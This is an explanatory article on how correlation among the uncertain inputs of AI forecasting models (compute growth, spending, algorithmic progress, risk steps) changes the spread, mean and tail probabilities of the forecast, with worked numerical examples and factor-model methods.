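# Dependence and correlation among parameters in AI forecasting models

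## What it means for the inputs of an AI forecast to depend on each other

Forecasts about AI often come from a model, a calculation that turns a few uncertain quantities into an estimate of when some capability will arrive, how fast progress will be after that, or how likely a catastrophe is. The quantities the model uses but does not compute, such as the yearly growth of spending on AI, are its parameters, or inputs. Nobody knows their values, so forecasters usually give each input a range and have a computer try many combinations. Two inputs depend on each other when learning the value of one changes what we should believe about the other. Many inputs to AI forecasts plausibly depend on each other, and a forecaster who ignores this can misstate the forecast's uncertainty and sometimes its central estimate. Engineers, nuclear safety analysts and insurers faced this problem long before AI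 forecasters did, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### A forecast made of random draws

Many forecasts of advanced AI start from effective compute: the computation that goes into training an AI system, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Better algorithms count as extra computation. In the report on AI progress that Tom Davidson wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, one arithmetic operation with the software of 2025 may be worth ten with the software of 2020. Davidson, whose Full Takeoff Model builds on this decomposition, splits the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

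effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Since the factors multiply, their growth rates add. If each rate counts orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) per year, then

g = g(algorithms) + g(computation per dollar) + g(spending)

Adding the growth rates of factors gives the exact growth rate of their product when the rates are in OOMs per year or continuously compounded, but not when they are ordinary yearly percentages. If two factors each grow by 50% a year, for example, their product grows by 125%, not 100%.

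Suppose an AI with some stated capability requires D OOMs more effective compute than today's largest training run. If effective compute grows at a constant rate of g OOMs a year, the wait is T = D / g years. As an invented example, suppose D is 6 and algorithms contribute 0.5 OOMs a year, computation per dollar 0.1 and spending 0.4. Then g is 1 OOM a year and the wait is six years.

That answer rests on four guesses. Monte Carlo simulation replaces each guess with a range. The computer draws a value for every input at random, calculates T, stores it and begins again, perhaps ten thousand times. The stored values form a distribution. If half the runs cross the required level within seven years, the median forecast is seven years, and the earliest tenth of the runs marks the tenth percentile. Three such runs, again with invented numbers, might look like this:

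| Run | Algorithms (OOMs/year) | Computation per dollar (OOMs/year) | Spending (OOMs/year) | Distance (OOMs) | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 14 |

Run 3 has a slow value in every column. How often a simulation produces runs like this depends on how the computer draws values for the four inputs, not just on their ranges.

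### What separate draws assume

An input's marginal distribution is its distribution regardless of the values of the other inputs. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, write that risk analysts usually build the input to a model by specifying the marginals and then the dependence between them. They argue that the second step is perhaps just as important as the first and has received much less attention. A modeller who draws each input separately from its own marginal is still specifying the dependence, perhaps without realising it, because drawing separately makes the inputs independent.

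Independence has an exact meaning. Inputs X and Y are independent if, for all values x and y,

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = P(X ≤ x) × P(Y ≤ y)

Independent inputs with finite variances have a correlation of zero. A modeller who draws each input separately therefore assumes zero correlation between every pair of inputs, even without specifying any correlations.

The same marginals can be consistent with different correlations. Suppose spending growth and chip progress are each equally likely to be fast or slow. If a simulation draws them independently, both are fast in 25% of runs. A simulation in which both are fast in 40% of runs, both are slow in 40%, and the two differ in the remaining 20% has the same marginals but a correlation of 0.6. The marginals alone give no reason to prefer the first simulation. Zero is the right correlation if the modeller has grounds for thinking that a particular pair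 is unrelated, but a lack of data on how the pair moves together is not such a ground, because not knowing a correlation is different from knowing that it is zero. Ferson and colleagues hold that assuming independence requires reliable evidence or a compelling argument. They attribute the assumption's popularity partly to mathematical convenience and the analyst's laziness, and partly to a shortage of workable alternatives.

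Drawing inputs separately can also produce combinations that make no sense. Davidson's simulation, for instance, excludes cases in which the gap between partly capable and fully capable AI is larger than the gap between today's systems and fully capable AI.

Three or more inputs can be dependent even when every pair of them is independent, so checking each pair is not enough. Klüppelberg and Stelzer, in *Dealing with Dependent Risks*, give the example of two unrelated thunderstorms, each with an even chance of hail. The three events are hail in the first storm, hail in the second, and the storms being alike (hail in both or in neither). Any two of these events are independent, but the three together are not, because hail in both storms guarantees that the storms are alike. The probability of all three is therefore 1/4, whereas independence would require 1/8.

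### Pearson correlation, rank correlation and their blind spots

When people say "correlation" without qualification they usually mean Pearson's coefficient, written ρ. It starts from the covariance, which is the average product of the two inputs' deviations from their means. The covariance is positive if the inputs tend to lie above their means together and below them together. Dividing by the two standard deviations removes the units:

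ρ(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / √(var(X) × var(Y))

The linear correlation ρ lies between −1 and 1, and equals −1 or 1 only if one input is an exact straight-line function of the other. It fully describes the dependence between inputs that follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several variables). Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010), call it a natural measure for joint normal distributions and for the somewhat wider family of elliptical distributions. It can mislead when the inputs follow other distributions.

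The correlation ρ depends on the scale of measurement. Converting dollars to euros doesn't change it, but taking logarithms does. For Danish fire insurance claims from 1980 to 1990, Klüppelberg and Stelzer found that the correlation between damage to a building and damage to its contents was 0.51 for losses in kroner and 0.38 for their logarithms. AI forecasters often switch between such scales, for example from raw computation to orders of magnitude or from growth rates to doubling times, so a correlation of 0.5 is hard to interpret unless the forecaster states the scale.

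Rank correlation, which Charles Spearman introduced, replaces each value with its position in the order, so that 1.7, 9.3, 7.2 and 5.3 become 1, 4, 3 and 2, and then applies Pearson's formula to the positions. Taking logarithms of positive numbers preserves their order, so it does not change the rank correlation. Suppose one input takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 while another takes 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The rank correlation is 1 because the second input rises whenever the first does. Pearson's ρ is only 0.76 because the points do not lie on a straight line, but it becomes 1 if the second input is expressed in orders of magnitude.

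Ranks, however, discard the size of the values. The step from 1,000 to 10,000 counts for no more than the step from 1 to 10, even if the forecast depends on the larger step. Each coefficient also summarizes a whole pattern in one number, so two inputs might be closely linked at their extremes and hardly at all in the middle without either coefficient showing it.

Covariance and correlation can both be zero even when one input completely determines another. In the standard textbook example, which Klüppelberg and Stelzer also use, X is normally distributed with mean zero and Y = X². The covariance of X and Y is zero because the contributions from positive and negative values of X cancel.

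The same thing could happen in an AI forecast. Suppose spending growth is equally likely to be low, middling or high. When it is low, laboratories dismiss researchers, and when it is high, they move researchers to building data centres. Algorithmic progress is therefore 0.2 OOMs a year in both cases, compared with 0.5 when spending growth is middling. Pearson's coefficient and the rank correlation are both zero, although spending growth determines algorithmic progress exactly. A modeller who looked only at these coefficients would draw the two inputs independently, and a third of the simulated cases of high spending growth would then have algorithmic progress of 0.5 OOMs a year, which is impossible in this example.

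Ferson and colleagues show how much dependence can matter even when inputs are uncorrelated. They took two inputs, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25, and constructed ten patterns of dependence between them, all with a correlation of zero or very close to it. In some patterns the sum of the inputs could never fall below 14, while in others it fell below 14 almost 30% of the time. Independence is therefore a stronger assumption than zero correlation, and a modeller who draws each input separately is assuming independence.

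### Dependence in the world and dependence in knowledge

Inputs can depend on each other because something in the world moves them together. In AI, the obvious example is investment. It pays for chip designers and factories, which raise computation per dollar, and for researchers and their experiments, which raise algorithmic efficiency. It also pays directly for larger training runs. A funding boom would speed up all three growth rates in the running example, and a crash would slow them. This literature calls such an influence a shared driver. Safety engineers call it a common cause, such as a fire or flood that disables several components whose failures the designers had assumed to be unrelated. Ferson and colleagues cite an engineering handbook's claim that such failures can often dominate random hardware failures.

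Inputs can also depend on each other because one mistaken belief can bias several estimates. Suppose a forecaster treats scores on standard tests as an accurate measure of what AI systems can usefully do, but the scores overstate it. The forecaster will then overestimate recent algorithmic progress and underestimate how much further AI has to go. Both errors make the forecast date too early. The two estimates are correlated because they rest on the same reading of the tests, even if the quantities themselves are unrelated. For example, the required level of effective compute may be a fixed number, which can't vary with algorithmic progress, but the forecaster's estimate of it can still vary with the estimate of that progress.

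This division follows an older one between two kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) distinguishes uncertainty due to inherent randomness, as in a coin flip, from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the two often occur together and interact in engineering practice.

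A forecast has to represent both sources of dependence, because modeling one does not account for the other. If every investor published a binding ten-year plan tomorrow, most of the uncertainty about investment would disappear, along with the dependence it creates, but the misreading of the tests would still bias two inputs in the same direction. Better tests would not stop a funding crash from slowing chips and algorithms together. When the two sources are unrelated, their contributions to the covariance add, so a model that includes only one gets the total wrong, and may even get its sign wrong if the contributions have opposite signs.

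*Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* offers some evidence, from outside AI, on which source of dependence matters more. It examines a fault tree, a diagram that traces the failure of a system back to failures of its parts, with six basic events. The analysis separates "objective" dependence between the failures themselves from "state-of-knowledge" dependence between the estimates of their probabilities. Both changed the result significantly, and objective dependence was likely to have a much larger effect wherever it was present. That ranking is weak evidence about AI, because it rests on one small tree, and machine parts fail often enough for engineers to learn their failure rates. The next decade of AI spending, by contrast, will happen only once, and nobody has yet observed how much effective compute a given capability requires. Much more of the uncertainty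 in AI forecasts therefore comes from ignorance, so shared errors in belief can distort them more.

### Models that give dates and models that give risks

The running example belongs to a family of models that forecast dates or speeds. Timeline models estimate the year when AI will reach some threshold, and takeoff models estimate how long AI will take to go from a stated high capability to a much higher one. In both, the inputs that depend on each other are quantities that a formula adds, multiplies or divides.

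Another family of models estimates the probability of a catastrophe by breaking it into steps (people build very capable AI, the AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, people fail to stop it) and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Multiplying the probabilities of two events gives the chance of both only if the events are independent. Ferson and colleagues give the example of two events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22. If the events are independent, the probability of both is 0.0638. If they are not, it could be as high as 0.22, when the rarer event never happens without the other, or as low as zero, when the two never happen together.

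Careful modellers avoid this problem by making each step conditional on the earlier ones, for example by estimating the chance that the AI has unintended aims, given that people have built it. Multiplying the probabilities is then correct however the events depend on each other, provided the modeller knows the conditional probabilities. Nobody knows them, so modellers have to estimate them, and this reintroduces dependence in knowledge. A person's worldview, or general picture of how AI will go, can push all the estimates up or down together. Someone who expects AI systems to be hard to control will tend to give a high probability both to the AI having unintended aims and to people failing to stop it. If that expectation is wrong, both estimates are too high, even though they are conditional.

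## How correlation widens, narrows or shifts the output

The effect of correlation depends on how a model combines its inputs, such as by adding, multiplying or dividing them. In a sum, correlation changes the spread but not the mean. In a product, it also changes the mean. When the tightest of several bottlenecks sets the output, correlation can shift the whole distribution.

### The variance of a sum

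The variance of an input is its average squared deviation from the mean, and the standard deviation σ is the square root of the variance. If Z = X + Y, then in every run Z deviates from its mean by the deviation of X plus the deviation of Y. Squaring this gives the two squared deviations and twice their product. The average of the product is the covariance, ρσxσy, so

var(X + Y) = σx² + σy² + 2ρσxσy

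The mean of Z is the sum of the means of X and Y, whatever ρ is. The National Academies' *Functions of Random Variables* explains that a Monte Carlo simulation applies ordinary arithmetic to each pair of drawn values. Each run is therefore correct on its own, but neglecting a correlation distorts the output because it changes how often high values of X are paired with high values of Y.

With n inputs, every pair adds a covariance term:

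var(X₁ + … + Xₙ) = Σ σᵢ² + 2 Σ ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ (the second sum runs over all pairs)

Three inputs have three pairs, ten have 45 and a hundred have 4,950, so the pairs soon outnumber the inputs. If all inputs have the same σ and every pair has the same ρ, the formula shrinks to

var = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The standard deviation is then √(1 + (n − 1)ρ) times what it would be under independence. At ρ = 0.2 that factor is 1.18 for three inputs, 1.67 for ten and 4.56 for a hundred. Smart, in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis*, warns people who estimate the cost of large projects that if they assume zero correlation among 100 cost elements when the true value is 0.2, they underestimate the standard deviation of the total by about 80%. A later section covers the standard values of ρ that cost analysts have for such cases.

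A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives a smaller example. A company invests $10 million in property in each of ten states and expects a profit of $1 million from each, with a standard deviation of $1.3 million. If the profits are uncorrelated, the total has a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $4.1 million. If the correlation between each pair of states is 0.9, the mean stays the same but the standard deviation rises to $12.4 million. If the total is normally distributed, the chance of losing money rises from under 1% to about 21%. The lecture compares this to the financial crisis, when investors had spread their money over many housing markets but the markets fell together.

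By the same arithmetic, a more detailed model can look more certain just because it has more independent draws. Suppose, as an invented example, that a forecaster gives algorithmic progress a relative standard deviation of 50%, meaning half its mean. She then splits it into ten equal contributions, such as better architectures and better training data, gives each the same 50%, and draws them independently. The relative standard deviation of the total falls to 16%, though she has learned nothing new about algorithms. With a correlation of ρ = 0.6 between the contributions, it would be 40%.

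### Three growth rates and a waiting time

The forecast of effective compute from the previous section is a sum of this kind. In an example with invented numbers, algorithms contribute 0.35 OOMs a year, computation per dollar 0.15 and spending 0.45, with standard deviations of 0.12, 0.05 and 0.15. The growth rates are normally distributed, and the required level of capability is exactly 6 OOMs away. Total growth has a mean of 0.95 OOMs a year, so the central estimate of the wait is 6 / 0.95, or 6.3 years.

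If the parameters are independent, the variance of total growth is 0.12² + 0.05² + 0.15² = 0.0394, and the standard deviation is about 0.20. If each pair has correlation ρ, the variance increases by 2ρ(0.12 × 0.05 + 0.12 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.15) = 0.063ρ. Faster growth means a shorter wait, so the 90th percentile of growth gives the 10th percentile of the wait, and the 10th percentile of growth gives the 90th percentile of the wait.

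| Correlation between each pair of growth rates | Standard deviation of total growth (OOMs/year) | 10th percentile of the wait (years) | Median (years) | 90th percentile (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 11.1 |

Going from ρ = 0 to ρ = 1 does not move the median, so a forecaster who reports only a median year would never notice the missing correlation. The range widens from 3.6 years to 6.7, mostly on the late side. The early end moves about half a year earlier, and the late end moves about two and a half years later. Growth spreads evenly in both directions, but the wait is 6 divided by growth, so a given drop in growth adds more time when growth is already slow.

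Algorithms and spending have the two largest standard deviations, and their correlation accounts for 57% of the extra variance from the three pairs. Evidence about how these two move together would be more useful here than evidence about how either one moves with chip prices.

### The sign rule

Correlation does not always widen the output. For a difference, the covariance term changes sign:

var(X − Y) = σx² + σy² − 2ρσxσy

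For a general model, let aᵢ be the amount by which the output changes when input i rises by one unit. If the uncertainties are modest, each pair of inputs adds about 2aᵢaⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ to the output's variance. Positive correlation therefore widens the output when both inputs move it in the same direction, and narrows it when they move it in opposite directions. Negative correlation does the reverse. The rule can fail if raising an input increases the output over part of that input's range and decreases it over the rest.

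*The Banker’s Handbook on Credit Risk* illustrates the rule with a revenue model that multiplies price by quantity. Revenue rises when either input rises. The standard deviation of revenue is 0.145 when the inputs are uncorrelated, 0.189 at a correlation of +0.9 and 0.072 at −0.9.

In an AI timeline the obvious opposed pair is the gap and the growth rate, because a larger gap lengthens the wait and faster growth shortens it. Suppose the gap in the running example is uncertain too, with a relative standard deviation of 25%, compared with about 21% for total growth when the three rates are independent. Taking natural logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, ln T = ln D − ln g, and for modest uncertainties the standard deviation of a logarithm is close to the relative standard deviation. With ρ now standing for the correlation between the logarithms of the gap and of total growth,

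var(ln T) ≈ 0.25² + 0.21² − 2ρ × 0.25 × 0.21

If both quantities are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, and have medians of 6 OOMs and 0.95 OOMs a year, the results are:

| Correlation between gap and growth | Log standard deviation of the wait | 10th to 90th percentile (years) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 3.8 to 10.5 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 4.2 to 9.6 |
| +0.5 | 0.23 | 4.7 to 8.5 |

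At a correlation of +0.5, the range is almost as narrow as it was when the gap was known exactly. Above about +0.6, adding uncertainty about the gap would make the forecast more precise, because a large gap would usually come with the fast growth needed to cross it.

The sign of the correlation depends on why the two estimates are linked. The forecaster in the previous section trusted flattering test scores, so she overestimated algorithmic progress and underestimated the gap. Uncertainty about how far to trust the tests therefore makes the correlation negative and the forecast wider. Uncertainty about the measuring unit could make the correlation positive. If an improvement in algorithms is worth more OOMs than the forecaster thought, recent growth was faster, but the remaining gap, measured in the same unit, may also be larger.

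A model can also contain some correlations that widen the output and others that narrow it. If the three growth rates have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and total growth has a correlation of +0.5 with the gap, the log standard deviation of the wait is 0.27. Full independence gives 0.33, so ignoring every correlation would make this forecast too wide. Ferson and colleagues warn that neglecting dependence can make the spread too large or too small.

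Even a modeller who thinks about each pair of inputs must take care to get the sign of the correlation right. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how large AI training runs could become by 2030 and lists the rank correlations between its model's inputs, with a reason for each. One of its estimates combines the power available, the energy efficiency of the chips and the length of the training run, each of which increases the size of the run. The paper sets the correlation between run length and improvement in chip efficiency at −0.7, on the grounds that slow improvement could lead developers to train for longer. Under the sign rule, this negative correlation narrows the output.

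The list also gives run length a correlation of +0.5 with the growth of power capacity. The stated reason is that people will want to train for longer if power is a large constraint. But power is a constraint when capacity grows slowly, so this reason implies a negative correlation. Unless the model's code reverses the scale of one of the inputs, the positive value widens the output, whereas a negative one would narrow it.

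### When the mean moves too

The mean of a sum does not depend on correlation, but the mean of a product does. Rearranging the definition of covariance gives

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + cov(X, Y)

where E stands for the mean. Suppose that a laboratory's spending and its computation per dollar each have a mean of 10 in some unit and a standard deviation of 5. The product of the means is 100. If ρ is 0.6, the covariance is 0.6 × 5 × 5 = 15 and the true mean is 115. The mean rises because the best draws of one factor tend to multiply the best draws of the other.

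The effect is much larger for quantities that are uncertain by whole orders of magnitude. Modellers often treat these as lognormal. Let ln X and ln Y have means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation ρ, and let the two follow a joint normal distribution. The logarithm of the product is then normal too, and

median of XY = exp(m₁ + m₂)

mean of XY = exp(m₁ + m₂ + ½(s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂))

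A correlation of ρ between the two factors leaves the median of their product unchanged but multiplies the mean by exp(ρs₁s₂), relative to independence. If each factor has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude (1.15 in natural logarithms), the mean of the product is 3.8 times the median at ρ = 0, 8.3 times at ρ = 0.6 and 14 times at ρ = 1. The mean rises because positive correlation spreads the logarithm equally up and down, and in ordinary units a tenfold increase adds far more than a tenfold decrease subtracts.

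How much correlation matters depends on which statistic the forecaster reports. Multiplying average spending by average efficiency to get the average size of a future training run could give an answer that is wrong by a factor of two or more. Reporting the median wait risks a smaller error. In the lognormal example with an uncertain gap, the median wait is 6.3 years whether ρ is −0.5, 0 or +0.5, while the mean falls from 6.8 to 6.7 to 6.5 years.

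The earlier example with normally distributed growth shows why the mean wait can be a poor summary. A normal distribution occasionally gives growth rates near or below zero, and a few such runs can produce waits of centuries. Strictly, the mean wait does not exist in this example, and a simulation's average depends on which extreme runs happen to occur. Higher correlation makes these runs more common, though they have little effect on the median.

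The median can still shift a little if the inputs are skewed. Krupa (2011), in *A Comparison of Correlation in Technical and Programmatic Risk and Cost Risk*, ran a model of a construction project's cost twice, once with independent inputs and once with a correlation of 0.6 between related ones such as wage rates and material prices. Correlation moved the 10th percentile from 10% to 16% below the original estimate and the 90th from 29% to 40% above it, while the median fell from 6% above the estimate to 4% above. A likely reason is that costs in this model were more likely to overrun than to fall short. Adding up independent skewed inputs tends to even out the skew, but correlated inputs keep more of it, which leaves the total with a longer upper tail and a median further below its mean.

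### Bottlenecks and minima

Some models take the smallest of their main quantities instead of adding or multiplying them. If a training run needs both electricity and chips, the scarcer one limits its size. Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 takes the smallest of four limits, set by power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (the time a signal takes to pass through a model during training). Together, these allowed a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly 10,000 times the largest when the estimate was made. Power and chips were the tightest limits.

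For two normally distributed limits X and Y, Nadarajah and Kotz (2008), in *Exact Distribution of the Max/Min of Two Gaussian Random Variables*, give an exact formula for the mean of the smaller one. If the limits have the same mean μ and the same standard deviation σ, it reduces to

E[min(X, Y)] = μ − σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

The expected minimum is below the mean of either limit because each run uses the lower of two draws. Positive correlation narrows this gap, and for limits with the same mean and standard deviation the gap disappears at ρ = 1, because the two are equal in every run. With unequal means or standard deviations, the gap still shrinks as ρ rises, because it depends on the standard deviation of X − Y, which by the subtraction formula is smaller when the correlation is positive.

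As an invented example, suppose power and chips would each allow training runs to grow by 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), with a standard deviation of 0.5 OOMs. A modeller who takes the smaller of the two central estimates gets 4 OOMs, or 10,000-fold growth.

| Correlation between the two limits | Expected minimum (OOMs) | As a multiple of today's run | Chance that both allow 4 OOMs | Chance that both allow 4.5 OOMs |
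|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.72 | 5,200 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.80 | 6,300 | 33% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 4.00 | 10,000 | 50% | 16% |

Here, unlike in the sum, correlation shifts the central estimate. It also widens the distribution somewhat, raising the standard deviation from 0.41 to 0.5 OOMs. More bottlenecks make the penalty larger. With four equal limits instead of two, the expected minimum is 3.49 OOMs under independence and 3.64 at ρ = 0.5. If the same investors would pay to relieve all the bottlenecks, a modeller who keeps adding them and draws each one separately will therefore tend to underestimate the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power capacity and growth in chip production because large investments in chips would probably come with investments in power.

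Suppose a model takes the minimum of several dates because a capability arrives when the first of several routes to it succeeds. Positive correlation again raises the expected minimum, but here a higher minimum means a later arrival. Independent routes give many separate chances of an early success, while routes that all depend on the same hard problem effectively give only one.

Two quantities can also be correlated because a model calculates both from the same input. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or human researchers. In this model, acceleration sustains itself only if the smaller of two returns exceeds 1. One is the return to efficiency (how much research AI does with a given amount of computation), and the other is the return to capability (the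 share of research tasks AI can do at all). Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability.

Each return is a ratio with the growth of research inputs in its denominator. If research inputs grew faster than the data suggest, both returns are lower. The returns are therefore correlated even if the simulation draws its underlying inputs independently, and the probability that both exceed 1 is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Tadepalli finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulated cases. Drawing each return separately from its published range would lose this correlation and give a lower figure.

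### Early and late arrivals

Readers of a timeline often care more about an extreme outcome, such as advanced AI arriving within three years, than about the median. The probabilities of such outcomes are much more sensitive to correlation than the standard deviation is, and ignoring correlation causes a larger proportional error for more extreme outcomes. Suppose correlation raises the standard deviation of a normal distribution by 40%, as ρ = 0.6 did for the three growth rates. The chance of exceeding the mean by one of the original standard deviations rises from 16% to 24%. For two it rises from 2.3% to 7.7%, and for three from 0.13% to 1.6%, a twelvefold increase.

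In the example with a gap of exactly 6 OOMs, arrival within three years would require growth of 2 OOMs a year, more than twice the central estimate. The probability is about 1 in 16 million under independence and 1 in 13,000 at ρ = 0.6. Neither number should be taken literally, but the correlation raises the probability more than a thousandfold. For less remote events, the change is large enough that it could affect a decision. The chance of arrival within four years rises from 0.3% to 2.4%, and the chance of a wait longer than ten years rises from 3.9% to 10.4%. Because both extremes become more likely, the correlation does not make the forecast as a whole more aggressive, even though it makes early arrival more plausible.

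When the gap is also uncertain, the three-year probability depends on the sign of the correlation between gap and growth. It is 3.1% at a correlation of −0.5, 1.1% if the two are independent, and 0.07% at +0.5. A government deciding whether to prepare for such an early arrival could reasonably treat 3.1% and 0.07% differently, even though both come from the same marginal distributions and the same median.

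Ferson and colleagues note that ignoring dependence can leave the centre of a distribution about right but make the tail probabilities highly inaccurate. They consider this especially harmful because risk assessments often concern extremes. The calculations above also assume that inputs are as closely linked at their extremes as the normal distribution implies. A funding crash or a research breakthrough might link them more closely, which could make extreme outcomes more likely at the same correlation.

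### When correlation hardly matters

Correlation has little effect on the spread of the output if one input is much more uncertain than the rest. For example, if two inputs have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.6, the correlation raises the standard deviation of their sum by 26%. The increase is 11% if one input's standard deviation is a fifth of the other's, and 6% if it is a tenth. *Limiting the propagation of error in probabilistic risk assessment*, a study of health risks from mercury pollution, found that the most widely dispersed input controlled the spread of the output and that less dispersed inputs added little or nothing to it.

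Tadepalli's model partly fits this case. Learning the rate of efficiency progress alone would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about self-sustaining acceleration, while learning all the other inputs together would resolve 24%. Such acceleration occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. A correlation between two of the minor inputs would probably change the 49% very little. A correlation between efficiency progress and another important input could still change it, because much of the uncertainty depends on how the inputs combine.

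Some risk analysts have argued that correlation rarely deserves much attention. Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, looked for rules of thumb for when an analyst can safely ignore it, using formulas like the ones above for normal and lognormal inputs. Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995), in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, added, multiplied and divided pairs of inputs with normal, lognormal, uniform and triangular distributions. They found that correlation usually had little effect on the main part of the output distribution unless the correlation and the variances were large, and that the choice of distribution probably mattered more.

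The warning against refining correlations while guessing at the marginal distributions is useful, but it applies only partly to AI forecasts. Compared with independence, correlation between two equally uncertain inputs can raise the standard deviation of their sum by at most 41%, whereas correlation among ten can more than triple it. AI forecasts often have more than two important inputs, their uncertainties can span orders of magnitude, and the probabilities that attract attention are often in the tails.

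Correlation also had little effect in Krupa's second model, which added up the costs of risks that either happen or don't. Giving the random draws behind three groups of three risks a correlation of 0.6 changed each percentile of the total by less than 1% of the project estimate. In many runs a risk did not occur and cost nothing, which reduced the correlation between the actual costs to about 0.3. Correlation can matter much more when a catastrophe requires several events to all happen than it did in this sum of costs. A link between the events can change the catastrophe's probability many times over, as the two-event example in the previous section showed.

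## Modelling the shared driver: latent variables, hierarchies and causal links

A correlation of 0.6 between algorithmic progress and spending measures how closely they move together but doesn't explain why. A modeller who thinks that investment drives both can add investment to the model and let it produce the correlation. The simplest way is to treat investment as a latent variable, which the model draws at random but nobody observes directly. A more ambitious way is to model how money turns into better chips and algorithms.

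### One factor behind several inputs

Start by expressing each input as a number of standard deviations above or below its mean, and call the result Xᵢ. In a one-factor model,

Xᵢ = aᵢF + √(1 − aᵢ²) eᵢ

F is the shared factor, here investment, and eᵢ is everything that affects input i alone. In each run the computer draws F once and a separate e for every input, all independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The loading aᵢ, a number between −1 and 1, sets how strongly input i responds to the factor. The square root keeps the variance of Xᵢ at aᵢ² + (1 − aᵢ²) = 1, so changing the loadings does not alter the marginal distributions.

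The average product of Xᵢ and Xⱼ is their correlation. The e terms are unrelated to each other and to F, so they add nothing to that average, and what remains is

ρᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ

If algorithms, computation per dollar and spending each have a loading of √0.6, or about 0.77, every pair has the correlation of 0.6 used in the running example. In a run where F is −1.5, a poor decade for investment, algorithmic progress falls from 0.35 OOMs a year to 0.35 − 1.5 × 0.77 × 0.12 = 0.21 before the separate draws are added. Progress in computation per dollar likewise falls from 0.15 to 0.09, and spending growth from 0.45 to 0.28. At these rates, the wait grows from about six years to about ten.

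In this example, investment accounts for 60% of the variance of each growth rate but 80% of the variance of their total, because the separate draws, unlike the shared one, partly cancel when the rates are added. Knowing the future course of investment would cut the standard deviation of total growth from 0.28 to 0.13.

A one-factor model also needs fewer numbers. For ten inputs, it uses ten loadings instead of 45 pairwise correlations. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop of 22 experts on models of AI misuse. They report that most current models assume independent parameters, which they consider rarely justified. They add that good alternatives require much more work because the number of pairs grows so fast.

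Using loadings also avoids the inconsistencies that can arise when correlations are set pair by pair. If chips and algorithms each have a correlation of 0.9 with investment, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62, so a value of zero is impossible. GAO, the US government's audit office, warns in its schedule guide that setting coefficients pair by pair often produces such inconsistencies.

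A single factor may not be enough. The forecaster in the first section misread AI test scores, which linked her estimates of algorithmic progress and the remaining gap for reasons unrelated to investment. A second factor, M, can represent that error. With loadings bᵢ on M, the correlation between parameters i and j becomes aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ. If algorithmic progress has a loading of 0.4 on M, and the gap has loadings of −0.5 on M and zero on the investment factor, their correlation is −0.2. The gap and spending stay uncorrelated as long as spending has no loading on M.

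### Hierarchical priors

Several parameters often belong to one family, such as the contributions of better architectures and better training data to algorithmic progress. A prior is a distribution that represents what a forecaster believes before seeing the data. A hierarchical prior has two levels: the computer first draws a common mean for the family, with standard deviation τ, and then draws each member around that mean, with standard deviation s. Two members have a correlation of

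ρ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

This is a one-factor model with equal loadings. It prevents the false precision of the previous section's example, where ten independent contributions, each with a relative standard deviation of 50%, gave a total with a relative standard deviation of only 16%. If the contributions instead share a mean with a relative standard deviation of τ = 39%, and vary independently around it with s = 32%, each still has a relative standard deviation of about 50%, but the total's is √(τ² + s²/10), or 40%. Splitting progress into a hundred contributions would still leave it at about 39%.

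The hierarchy also lets evidence about one parameter inform the others. Here ρ is 0.6, so if one contribution turns out to be a standard deviation larger than expected, the forecaster should raise her expectation for each of the others by 0.6 standard deviations. Under independent priors she would learn nothing about them.

The same structure works for probabilities. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI system that is useful for creating malware will probably also be useful for evading detection. In an invented example, an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 3% of the time. Suppose instead that the system is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance at every step, or weak, with a 20% chance. Each step still succeeds half the time overall, but the whole attack succeeds 16% of the time.

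Two or three related parameters provide little information about τ, which describes how far their common mean might be from the forecaster's guess. She therefore often has to choose τ, and with it the correlation, by judgment. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling dependence can introduce hyperparameters (parameters that govern the distributions of other parameters) so uncertain that they defeat its purpose. Trying several values of τ is a better response to this uncertainty than returning to independence, which fixes τ at zero.

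### From a factor to a mechanism

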